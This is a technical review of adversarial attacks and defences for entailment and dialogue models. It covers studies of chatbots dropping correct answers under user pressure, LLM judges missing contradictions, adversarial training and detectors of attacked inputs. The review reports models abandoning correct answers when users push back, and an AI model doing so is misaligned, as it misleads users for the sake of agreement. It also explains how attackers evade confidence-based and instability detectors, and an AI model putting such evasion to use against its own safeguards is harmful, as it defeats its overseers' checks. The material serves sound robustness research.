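*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) measured how long models keep a correct answer during a conversation. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 700 questions from 39 mostly academic subjects. The analysis covered only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. The user then sent up to eight follow-ups, including "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to expertise and a false agreement that named a wrong answer ("I completely agree, the answer is clearly…").

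The analysis uses survival methods, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the first wrong answer comes in round t, given that all earlier answers were correct. The probability of still being correct after round t is:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

In one set of 140 test conversations, 88 went wrong within eight rounds, so the survival rate S(8) was 37%. A constant hazard of about 12% per round would give the same rate, but the average failure would then come near round four. The actual average was 5.7, which fits Li and colleagues' description of a risk that accelerates as the pressure continues. It isn't clear how they chose these 140 conversations. The full data has 36,951 turns, so the fifth they set aside for testing should contain more than 800 conversations.

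They then related the hazard to drift, the shift in meaning between two successive user messages. They defined drift as 1 minus the similarity of the two messages' sentence embeddings.

Their hazard model multiplies a baseline risk by a factor that depends on drift, the subject, the difficulty of the question and the model being tested:

h(t) = h₀(t) · exp(β · X(t))

X(t) stands for these features and β for their estimated weights. For GPT-4o, a one-unit increase in drift multiplied the hazard by about 4.7. In a second kind of model, which predicts the time to failure directly, the same increase reduced the predicted time by about 85%. Cumulative drift, the sum of all the shifts so far, appeared to make correct answers last 1.4 to 2.6 times as long.

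Neither result shows that a change of topic causes or prevents errors. The follow-ups come from eight fixed templates, so the drift between two messages depends almost entirely on which template follows which. High drift may mean only that the new message is a more effective challenge, such as one that names a wrong answer.

The protective effect of cumulative drift may only reflect how long conversations lasted. Cumulative drift grows with every round, and the second model uses a single summary of it for each conversation. If the sum stopped at the first wrong answer, the model would link more cumulative drift to longer survival even if drift had no effect. The paper also contradicts this protective effect elsewhere. It treats the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk and reports that they lasted a median of only 4.2 rounds.

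Li and colleagues also tried using their estimates as a warning system. In the 140 test conversations, it raised an alert before the first wrong answer in 76% of those that failed, and gave a false alarm in 19% of the others.

The questions mostly test factual knowledge, so the failure rate on entailment could be higher or lower. A model judging entailment is given the evidence, which should help it keep a correct verdict. But people often disagree about entailment labels, so a persistent user will find it easier to argue plausibly for a different one.

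### Edits that should change the answer

The survival study starts from correct answers, so it can detect only changes for the worse. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested for both over-sensitivity, where a model reacts to edits that shouldn't matter, such as a paraphrase, and over-stability, where it ignores edits that should matter, such as a negation. A model that drops a correct verdict after "Are you sure?" is over-sensitive, and one that keeps its verdict after "did" becomes "didn't" in the premise is over-stable.

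Their models generate replies and long predate today's chatbots. One, called VHRED, answered technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system. Niu and Bansal scored how well the technical verbs and nouns in its replies matched those in a human's reply, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Edit to the conversation | Verb score | Noun score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 |
| Automatic paraphrase (reply should stay the same) | 4.25 | 2.48 |
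| Added negation (reply should change) | 6.06 | 3.42 |
| Antonyms (reply should change) | 5.85 | 3.56 |

Paraphrasing lowered both scores significantly, but negation and antonyms had no significant effect. Niu and Bansal conclude that the model was ignoring changes of meaning. The evidence for this is weak, because the original scores were so low that most replies can't have matched the human's closely even before the changes. Negation also changed the replies about as much as swapping neighbouring words did (average similarity to the original replies was 0.69 for negation and 0.71 for swapping), so the model did react to the negation, though perhaps not to its meaning.

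Their other dataset gives a clearer case of over-stability. Two copies of a program exchange messages to find the one entry their private databases share. They succeeded 94% of the time with normal messages and 95% when random words replaced everything except the names of people, schools and other entities, so they were evidently ignoring the other words.

Training can reduce over-stability, but it needs a different objective. For harmless edits, Niu and Bansal trained the model to give the original reply to the edited text. For edits that change the meaning, they added a penalty:

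max(0, M + log P(t | a) − log P(t | s))

Here t is the original reply, s the original conversation, a the altered one, and M a margin of 0.1. The penalty disappears only when the reply is sufficiently more likely after the original conversation than after the altered one. After this training, negation lowered VHRED's verb score to 5.01, an improvement in this case.

### Contradictions that dialogue judges missed

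Two datasets apply entailment labels to conversation. Dialogue NLI pairs lines of dialogue with each other or with descriptions of a speaker. DECODE contains dialogues in which a speaker contradicts something they said earlier. Developers can use such data to train a model that checks whether a chatbot is consistent.

Developers also use general language models to grade dialogues, and an over-stable judge will give a contradictory reply nearly the same grade as a good one. Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, tested for this by damaging replies and dialogues in several ways. They counted a fault as detected if the judge's score fell by more than 0.2 for contradictory replies and swapped names, or by more than 0.1 for self-contradictions. The 200 self-contradicting dialogues came from DECODE. The table gives the share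 of faults each judge detected.

| Judge | Reply contradicts the conversation | Names swapped in reply | Speaker contradicts themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Tulu 13B | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Chimera 13B | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| WizardLM 13B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Baize 13B | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

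Every judge except ChatGPT missed swapped names more often than it missed contradictory replies. Sung and colleagues found a similar weakness in their entailment classifier, which often accepted hypotheses about the wrong speaker.

The judges may have been better at recognising contradictions than these figures suggest, because Zhang and colleagues asked them to rate relevance for the first two columns and engagingness for the third, not to look for contradictions. If someone who has just praised their dog says "I've never owned a pet", the reply is contradictory but still relevant. The comparison between judges is also rough, because PaLM 2 and ChatGPT gave ratings from 1 to 5, while each other model's score was its probability of answering "yes" to a question such as whether the reply was relevant. All seven models date from 2023, so the ratios may not hold for current judges.

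## Does training on attacked examples make entailment models more robust?

Training a classifier on attacked examples makes it much harder to fool with the same attack, but entailment classifiers usually become only slightly harder to fool with a different one. Some published gains in robustness are really gains in accuracy on difficult questions, with no attacker involved.

Developers can add attacked sentences to the training data, perturb the model's internal word vectors during training, or keep collecting new examples that fool the latest version of the model. The entailment results below are all for fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT and RoBERTa. The studies use large language models only to write and check training examples.

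### Adding attacked sentences to the training data

In the simplest method, a form of data augmentation, developers attack some of the training pairs, keep the original labels, and train on both versions. Retraining on trigger words used this method with a handful of words chosen in advance. A search attack like TextFooler is harder to use because it takes many queries per sentence, and its edits go out of date as the model learns.

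Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a cheaper attack for this purpose and called the whole procedure A2T, for "Attacking to Training". It looks for the model weights θ that minimise this average over the training data:

E[ L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y) ]

L is the loss on a text x with the correct label y. A(θ, x, y) is the attacked version of x, and α sets how much the attacked version counts. Yoo and Qi set α to 1, so both versions count equally. Training proceeds as follows:

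1. Train the model for one pass over the original data.
2. Shuffle the data and attack the current model until the successful edits amount to 20% of the training set (about 110,000 pairs for SNLI). Skip any pair that the attack fails on.
3. Train for one pass over the original and attacked pairs together.
4. Discard the attacked pairs and repeat steps 2 and 3 twice.

The attack saves time by ranking words by the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's vector, treating words with large gradients as important. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, however long the text is, whereas TextFooler queries the model once for every word it deletes.

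These results are old, but they cover both clean and attacked performance on SNLI. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The figures under attack are estimates based on the reported attack success rates and clean accuracy, assuming that each attack skipped the pairs the model already got wrong.

| Attack | BERT, ordinary training | BERT, A2T | RoBERTa, ordinary training | RoBERTa, A2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
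| None | 90.3 | 90.2 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| A2T's own | 42.2 | 76.1 | 47.2 | 83.6 |
| TextFooler | 2.3 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| BAE | 21.0 | 21.7 | 22.3 | 21.9 |
| PWWS | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| SememePSO | 7.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 13.4 |

Training BERT on examples generated by the A2T attack cut that attack's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%. When Yoo and Qi instead added a similar number of paraphrases, made by translating sentences into German and back, the rate fell only to 48.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from the attacked sentences rather than from having more data.

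After BERT was retrained on examples from Yoo and Qi's attack, TextFooler fooled it 92.2% of the time, down from 97.5%. Both attacks take synonyms from counter-fitted word vectors, but Yoo and Qi's attack has much stricter limits on its edits, so the model probably learned to withstand only mild edits.

The retrained BERT did better on adversarial sentences prepared in advance than on attacks aimed at it directly. Yoo and Qi tested it on 1,000 SNLI examples that TextFooler had altered to fool the ordinary BERT, and it got 42.0% right. When TextFooler could query the retrained model itself, accuracy was only about 7%. Even the 42% may not be due to the training, because in earlier tests by Jin and colleagues, two older models without such training got 55% and 58% right on SNLI sentences that had fooled BERT.

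### Perturbing word vectors during training

Developers can perturb the vectors that represent words inside the model during training, without producing attacked sentences. This is possible because vectors, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. The methods here look for the perturbation that most harms the model's predictions, whereas Yang and colleagues tried random noise on conversation entailment.

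Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, start from a min-max objective:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

X contains the vectors of all the words in the input, δ is the perturbation, and ε is its maximum size. The inner max searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer min adjusts the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation.

Finding the worst perturbation exactly isn't feasible, so FreeLB approximates it in K small steps:

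1. Start with a small random δ.
2. Compute the loss at X + δ, and its gradients with respect to both δ and the weights.
3. Save the gradient for the weights. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it back to size ε if it has become too large.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K steps, then update the weights once, using the average of the saved gradients.

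Suppose δ consists of two numbers and starts at (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1 and a maximum length of 0.15. If the first gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, δ moves to (0.06, 0.08). If the next gradient is (0, 5), δ becomes (0.06, 0.18). Its length is now 0.19, so FreeLB shrinks δ to (0.047, 0.142).

Standard adversarial training also takes K steps to find δ, but updates the weights using only the final point. FreeLB uses the weight gradients from every step. These gradients are the "free" part of the name because they take almost no extra computation, since the model has to do most of it anyway.

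FreeLB raised RoBERTa-large's clean accuracy from 90.2% to 90.6% on MNLI and from 86.6% to 88.1% on RTE. Zhu and colleagues wanted to improve clean accuracy and explicitly set security aside, so they didn't test any attack that edits words. They did measure how much the loss could rise within a small distance of each example, and on RTE, FreeLB reduced the median rise from 0.00051 to 0.00030. Even a rise of 0.00051 would lower the probability of the correct answer by only about 0.05%, so perturbations that small wouldn't have changed a typical verdict with or without FreeLB.

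### Penalising changed predictions

FreeLB trains the perturbed input to produce the correct label. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, instead train the model to make the same prediction before and after the perturbation, whatever that prediction is. They add this penalty to the ordinary loss:

λ · (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is an input's word vectors, x̃ᵢ is the perturbed version, n is the number of examples, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The function ℓ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

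ℓ(P, Q) = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) · log(pₖ / qₖ)

Suppose a two-label model gives entailment a probability of 0.9. If the perturbation lowers this to 0.8, the penalty ℓ is 0.08. If the probability falls to 0.6 instead, ℓ is 0.54, so the penalty grows much faster than the change in probability. The formula for ℓ doesn't use the correct label, although the ordinary loss still does.

SMART also limits how much the model's predictions can change from one update to the next. On RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples, SMART raised BERT's clean accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. Accuracy still reached 70.8% when Jiang and colleagues removed the penalty on perturbed inputs and kept only the limit on updates. Much of the benefit on small datasets may therefore come from less overfitting rather than from the penalty. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, where accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% with the full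 method but only to 84.8% without the penalty.

*Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents ALUM, which applies a similar penalty earlier, while the model is still learning general language by filling in hidden words. Comparing predictions with each other, rather than with the hidden word, suits this stage because several words may fit a gap equally well.

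The entailment evidence for SMART and ALUM comes mainly from ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. The next table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI. The MNLI figures come from separate copies trained on MNLI alone.

| Training | ANLI round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All of ANLI | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
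| Ordinary | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 53.7 | 90.2 |
| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 | 91.1 |
| ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 | 90.9 |

Both methods gained a little over three points on ANLI overall, mostly in the later rounds. The small drops in round 1 are within the margin of error for 1,000 questions. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain for ALUM, 7.3 points, because they compare its 57.0% with a baseline of 49.7%. In the original ANLI results, 49.7% is RoBERTa's score on only the test questions written by people whose work never appears in the training data. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the full test set, which makes ALUM's gain 3.3 points.

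In a smaller but better controlled experiment, Liu and colleagues pretrained one BERT with ALUM and another by the ordinary method for about the same length of time. After fine-tuning, the ALUM model scored 50.1% on ANLI, compared with 47.8% for the other.

These results don't show whether the models resist word substitutions, because neither group ran such an attack on an entailment model. Both groups also limited the change in each number of a word's vector to 0.00001, far less than the change from replacing one word with another. Zhu and colleagues call an attacker who can edit vectors strictly stronger than one who can edit only text, but that holds only if the limit is wide enough to include the vectors of the substitute words.

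### Collecting new examples from people

An attacker can adapt to a retrained model, so a developer can repeat the attack after each round of training. Nie and colleagues did this with crowdworkers in the three rounds that produced ANLI in 2019. The next table shows how training on each round's data affected a BERT classifier's accuracy, in percent.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MNLI matched |
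|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| Plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |

BERT's score on each round's questions rose most when the training data first included examples from that round. After training on more than 62,000 examples from the first two rounds, BERT still scored no better than guessing on the third. People wrote the third-round questions to fool RoBERTa rather than BERT, so BERT's low score isn't simply a result of how Nie and colleagues chose the questions.

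The collection process also measures robustness more directly, by recording how often people fool each new model. When the premises came from Wikipedia, workers produced confirmed errors in 8.1% of examples in round 2 and 6.9% in round 3, and the average number of attempts rose from 6.4 to 7.4. Both rounds used groups of RoBERTa models, but those in round 3 had also trained on the 45,460 examples from round 2. The extra training seems to have made the models slightly harder to fool, although the premises differed and the workers may have become more skilled.

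### VAULT: collecting new examples from a language model

*VAULT* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the crowdworkers with large language models to try to improve a RoBERTa-base model already trained on SNLI. Each round has five steps.

1. **Retrieval.** For each SNLI premise, VAULT finds similar SNLI examples for each of the three labels. It gives every candidate a score of 0.83 · s_sem + 0.17 · s_lex. The first term measures similarity of meaning, using sentence vectors from a model called BGE M3. The second measures shared words with BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight. VAULT puts both on a common scale before adding them.
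2. **Generation.** Llama 4 Scout receives the retrieved examples and writes a new hypothesis for the premise and a chosen label.
3. **Filtering.** RoBERTa classifies the new pair, and VAULT discards the pair if RoBERTa gets it right.
4. **Validation.** Three other language models (Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and Qwen3 32B) label the pair. VAULT keeps it only if all three choose the intended label.
5. **Retraining.** RoBERTa trains on a mixture of the new pairs and original SNLI pairs, and the process starts again with the updated model.

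Of about 30,000 candidates from each retrieval method, 6,637 examples remained with BGE and 5,991 with BM25. The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent when VAULT combined both kinds of retrieval. For comparison, Kazoom and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on GNLI, about 685,000 pairs that a language model wrote without targeting any particular weakness.

| Test set | Before | With GNLI | VAULT without validation | Full VAULT | Gain from full VAULT |
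|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.48 | 89.42 | 91.68 | 92.60 | 4.12 |
| ANLI | 75.04 | 77.07 | 78.91 | 80.95 | 5.91 |
| MNLI | 54.67 | 57.61 | 70.02 | 71.99 | 17.32 |

The retrieved examples account for the whole gain on SNLI but only a small part of the gain on MNLI. When Llama wrote hypotheses without examples in its prompt, the retrained RoBERTa scored 88.2% on SNLI, slightly below its score before retraining, and 67.9% on MNLI. The examples may help on SNLI by making the new hypotheses more like SNLI's. The generated hypotheses averaged 16 or 17 words, about twice the length of SNLI's, so they may also have weakened the link between long hypotheses and the neutral label. That would help on MNLI, where hypotheses are longer.

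The starting scores make all three gains hard to interpret. Yoo and Qi's RoBERTa, also trained only on SNLI, scored 91.6% on SNLI and 77.7% on MNLI with ordinary training. VAULT's final model scored only one point higher on SNLI and almost six points lower on MNLI. Its starting model may have been poorly trained, in which case more training of almost any kind could have helped. Kazoom and colleagues do not report a run that only continued training on SNLI, which would have tested this.

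The ANLI baseline, by contrast, is oddly high. VAULT's RoBERTa started at 75.0% without training on ANLI. Nie and colleagues' larger RoBERTa-large, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 31.1% on the full ANLI test set, and training on ANLI itself raised this only to 53.7%. The gap suggests that VAULT used a different selection of questions or scored them differently.

Kazoom and colleagues recommend a 1:4 training mixture, but they describe it in one place as four new examples for every SNLI example and in another as the reverse. With about 6,500 new examples, the mixture could include roughly 1,600 SNLI pairs or 26,000.

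### Accuracy on harder questions is not resistance to an attacker

VAULT's three test sets measure accuracy on fixed questions, not resistance to an attacker. SNLI and MNLI contain ordinary pairs. ANLI's questions were adversarial for the models of 2019, but nobody adapted them to VAULT's RoBERTa. A model that scores better on these sets gives an attacker fewer errors to exploit, but the scores don't show how easily someone could find the remaining errors. The difference can be large, as in A2T's results, where accuracy was 42% on prepared sentences and about 7% when the attacker could search again.

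VAULT could measure resistance with very little extra work, because each round already generates new hypotheses and checks which ones fool the current model. If the share that succeeded and passed validation fell from round to round, the model would be getting harder for Llama to fool. Nie and colleagues published this kind of figure for their crowdworkers, but Kazoom and colleagues report only accuracy on the three test sets. A stronger test would also run TextFooler on the model before and after retraining.

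### What the training costs

Producing the attacked sentences takes most of the extra time in A2T. Yoo and Qi's attack needed 5,988 seconds for 1,000 film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. At those speeds, attacking all 20,000 of their training reviews once would take 33 hours with their attack or 96 hours with TextFooler. They also found that training on more attacked reviews than the usual 20% didn't make BERT more robust.

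Perturbing vectors avoids the word search but adds computation to every training step. With three inner steps (K = 3), FreeLB needs about three times as many passes through the model as ordinary training. ALUM takes only one inner step, so each training step takes about 1.5 times as long, but using it in pretraining still took ten days on 16 graphics processors. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) use FreeLB with three inner steps as a baseline in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* and say that adversarial training often requires a lot of computation.

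Collecting examples repeatedly requires either people or several language models. ANLI's writers spent nearly five minutes on average on each confirmed error, not counting the time of the two or three people who checked it. VAULT needs no human writers or checkers, but it uses one large language model to write each candidate and three more to check the candidates that fool RoBERTa.

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy only slightly. A2T lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI by 0.1 points and RoBERTa's by 0.4, and training on all three rounds of ANLI data lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 1.1 points. FreeLB, SMART and ALUM improved clean accuracy on MNLI.

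A version of A2T that takes its replacement words from a masked language model caused the largest loss, lowering clean accuracy on SNLI by 2.4 points for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa. Yoo and Qi suspect wrong labels were the cause, since such replacements can change a sentence's meaning. If "fixing a bike" becomes "riding a bike" and the pair keeps its entailment label, training teaches the model to accept an unsupported claim.

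Wrong labels can also make a defence look better than it is, and may have done so in Yang and colleagues' dialogue experiment. When Yoo and Qi trained BERT with the masked-language-model version of their attack, that attack's success rate fell from 77.9% to 37.1%. They report no human check of the SNLI labels, so some of that gain may not be real robustness.

ANLI's training data, unlike its test sets, includes examples that the model got right and nobody checked. VAULT checks every new example, but with language models instead of people. (The paper mentions "human validation" once, but otherwise describes a fully automatic process.) Gemma alone accepted 16,147 examples, while all three judges together accepted only 6,438, so 60% of the labels Gemma accepted were rejected by at least one of the other two. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI rose from 91.0% with one judge to 92.1% with three, even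 though using three left far fewer examples to train on.

Judges can agree unanimously and still all be wrong. In one of VAULT's sample prompts, the last premise describes a young girl sitting down while eating, and Llama's attempted contradiction was "The girl threw the sandwich away." A person could reasonably call this neutral, because the premise doesn't mention a sandwich and she could have thrown one away before sitting down to eat something else. Kazoom and colleagues don't report whether the example passed validation.

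## Can attacked inputs be detected, cleaned or refused before the model answers?

A developer can leave the model unchanged, rather than adversarially training it, and either clean the input (undo the attacker's edits) or detect the attack and refuse to answer. Both methods can also be used with a model the developer can't retrain, such as one accessed through another company's interface. On entailment, cleaning has recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to word substitution, and detectors miss many attacks. The best-scoring system that refuses inputs got its score by leaving most of the attacked questions unanswered.

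### Correcting misspelled words

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested whether typos could be undone when an attacker could make one in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Under these rules, even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million versions. One defence was a spelling corrector, a small neural network trained on random typos, which repaired each sentence before BERT read it.

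Jones and colleagues also proposed a defence that simplifies the text instead of trying to recover the original words. They sorted 100,000 common words into groups, often putting words that can turn into the same typo together, and replaced every word with the most common member of its group. "Aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or "abet", and it becomes "at" because that word is more common. BERT then learns and answers from the simplified text, which most typos no longer affect. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the attack.

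| System | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.6 → 0.7 | 88.6 → 0.7 | 71.1 → 1.8 |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.0 → 15.4 | 87.4 → 10.7 | 63.5 → 1.4 |
| Spelling corrector, then BERT | 75.9 → 23.0 | 80.5 → 32.3 | 54.9 → 21.3 |
| Word groups, then BERT | 69.1 → 62.8 | 76.6 → 71.9 | 59.2 → 49.8 |

The last row gives the true worst case, because each sentence has so few simplified versions that Jones and colleagues could test them all. The figures in the other rows come from a limited search, so a more thorough attacker would probably lower them.

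Both defences reduce accuracy on clean text. The corrector lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by almost nine points, because a wrong correction damages a sentence that nobody attacked. The word groups lowered it by more than 15 points, compared with 11 on film reviews. An entailment label can depend on one word, so a model that can't distinguish "boat" from "boot" sometimes can't determine the answer. The 49.8% accuracy on RTE is no better than guessing, since RTE has two labels.

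### Rewriting the whole text

Attacks that use correctly spelled synonyms need a different defence. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to reverse TextFooler's edits. They trained it to restore the original sentence from every intermediate version of the attacked sentence as well as the final one, and to return unedited sentences unchanged.

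They compared it with several other defences. ADFAR detects suspicious texts, then randomly replaces words in them, taking account of how common the words are. Sample Shielding deletes random parts of the input and combines the predictions for what is left. The table gives results for BERT in percent. The figures under attack are 100 minus the attack success rate, so they may be slightly higher than accuracy over all examples.

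| Defence | MNLI, clean | MNLI, TextFooler | AG-News, clean | AG-News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 1.1 | 94.9 | 18.2 |
| ADFAR | 78.1 | 10.5 | 92.4 | 58.3 |
| Sample Shielding | 41.4 | 17.5 | 90.8 | 52.6 |
| T5 rewriter | 83.0 | 16.1 | 94.7 | 73.0 |

The rewriter hardly affected clean accuracy on either dataset, but it recovered far more accuracy under attack on news topics than on entailment. A loosely rewritten football report is still about sport, but in an entailment pair the rewriter has to restore the right word. If it sees "cycle", for example, it has to work out whether the writer meant a bicycle or a motorbike. Sample Shielding fails for a similar reason, because deleting part of a hypothesis can change whether it follows from the premise, while a news item with part of its text deleted usually still has a clear topic.

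The rewriter was also less effective against attacks it hadn't trained on. On MNLI, it raised the figure from 2.4% to 10.9% under PWWS, but only from 19.3% to 20.4% under BAE. A rewriter trained on film reviews helped with news items (18.2% to 30.8%) but barely helped on MNLI (1.1% to 2.8%).

A larger rewriter might do better. On film reviews, the average figure over five attacks rose from 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter to 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses a large language model as the rewriter. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) instructs a language model to return ordinary sentences unchanged and to edit attacked ones so that the classifier labels them correctly. I found no entailment results for either method.

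Those instructions would be awkward to follow on an entailment task. To know which label is correct, the rewriter must already have classified the pair, which makes the classifier almost redundant. The rewriter could also change the claim itself. Suppose the premise describes boys in soccer uniforms and someone claims that they are in band uniforms. If the rewriter treats "band" as an attacker's edit and changes it to "soccer", the system will approve the altered claim instead of assessing the original.

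### Detecting an attacked pair

A detector only has to flag altered inputs, not recover their original words. The simplest detector checks the classifier's confidence. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which tends to leave the classifier with low confidence in its new answer. The stray "g", for example, left BERT only 58% confident.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, showed how fragile this signal is. They let the attack keep searching after the label had changed, until the classifier was at least 70% confident in the wrong answer on SNLI. Then they tested several detectors on both kinds of attack:

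- **Low confidence.** The detector flags a pair if the classifier's top probability is low.
- **Odd wording.** GPT-2, an older language model, measures how unlikely the text is.
- **Rare words.** Substitutes are often rarer than the words they replace. The method from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) swaps rare words for common ones and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes a lot.
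- **Unusual hidden states.** The detector checks whether the classifier's internal representation of the pair lies in a region where ordinary training examples are sparse.
- **ADDMU.** Yin and colleagues' own detector measures how unstable the prediction is.

ADDMU combines two measures of instability. For data uncertainty, it makes 25 copies of an SNLI pair, hides each token with a probability of 10%, and averages the classifier's doubt about its original answer y:

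DU(x) = (1/25) Σᵢ (1 − p(y | xᵢ))

To measure model uncertainty, ADDMU leaves the text unchanged and runs the classifier ten times, each time switching off a random 20% of its internal units. It measures how much the label probabilities vary between runs. To put the two uncertainty measures on a common scale, ADDMU calculates, for each one, the share of ordinary examples with a value at least as high. If the shares are 5% and 10%, Fisher's method, a standard statistical formula, combines them into a value of about 0.03, so the pair looks suspicious.

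The next table shows what percentage of successful TextFooler attacks on an SNLI-trained BERT each detector caught. Yin and colleagues set each detector to raise a false alarm on at most 10% of ordinary pairs.

| Detector | Attack stops when the label changes | Attack continues to 70% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 56.7 | 26.8 |
| Odd wording | 40.2 | 44.1 |
| Rare words | 48.5 | 52.1 |
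| Unusual hidden states | 46.3 | 43.1 |
| ADDMU | 68.9 | 53.6 |

The longer search halved the confidence check's success and lowered ADDMU's score by 15 points, even though the attack wasn't designed to evade ADDMU. An attacker who knew about ADDMU could also search for edits that keep the prediction stable.

Attacks were again harder to detect in entailment than in topic classification. ADDMU caught 99.2% of the ordinary TextFooler attacks on AG-News. Hiding words is a good test there because an unattacked news item keeps its topic when a few words are missing. On SNLI, hiding a word can change the correct answer, so unattacked pairs look unstable too.

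Some of the attacks that ADDMU missed may not have been valid, because the edits changed the correct label. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel attacked film reviews. Among those attacked with BAE, the sentiment had changed in 60% of the reviews that ADDMU missed, compared with 14% of those it caught. They didn't repeat this check on SNLI.

A false alarm rate of 10% is also a much bigger problem in practice than in these tests, where half of the examples were attacks. If a fact-checking service receives 10,000 pairs and 100 are attacks, ADDMU would catch about 69 of them and flag up to 990 ordinary pairs, so up to about 93% of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. The title of *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) suggests that there may not be much room for improvement.

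### Entropy, stated certainty and hidden geometry

A language model that writes its answer offers other signals. *LLM Lies* (2023) proposes a refusal rule based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first words (strictly, tokens):

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is about 0.39 if the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each, and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. With a threshold of 1.6, the rule let through every ordinary prompt in the study. It refused 46.1% of one kind of attack prompt and 61.5% of another, both meant to make the model invent facts.

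The threshold doesn't transfer easily to entailment. The entropy over three labels can't exceed 1.10, so a threshold of 1.6 would trigger only if the model also gave probability to first words that aren't labels. The entropy would then reflect uncertainty about how to phrase the answer as much as uncertainty about the inference. An attacker can also look for edits that make the model give a wrong label with high confidence. *TF-Attack* (2024) reports that its edited texts get past an entropy filter more easily than those of older attacks, but its description doesn't make clear which texts had the higher entropy.

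*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tracks entropy through the whole user message and flags the message if entropy departs from its usual level for a sustained stretch. This suits the long strings that attackers append to harmful requests, but a single swapped synonym would probably be too short to detect.

Another option is to ask the model whether it is sure. In *R-Tuning* (2023), developers sort training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly. They then fine-tune it to add "I am sure" to its answers on the questions it got right, and "I am unsure" on the others. A later version of the method, described below, turns this into a score:

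c = p(sure) / (p(sure) + p(unsure))

If "sure" has a probability of 0.6 and "unsure" 0.2, c is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. But *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that attacks can substantially distort the confidence a model states. Formento and colleagues also used stated confidence to guide their search for synonyms.

The geometric approach changes the model's hidden states and never refuses. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, call their version PURE. It starts with the matrix X, which holds one vector for each token of the input, finds the direction v₁ in which those vectors are jointly largest, and removes it:

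X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

Suppose three tokens have the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1) and (4, 0). Their dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). This removes what the tokens had in common and keeps their differences. Wang and colleagues suspect that attacks exploit the dominant direction, and they fine-tune the model with this removal step built in.

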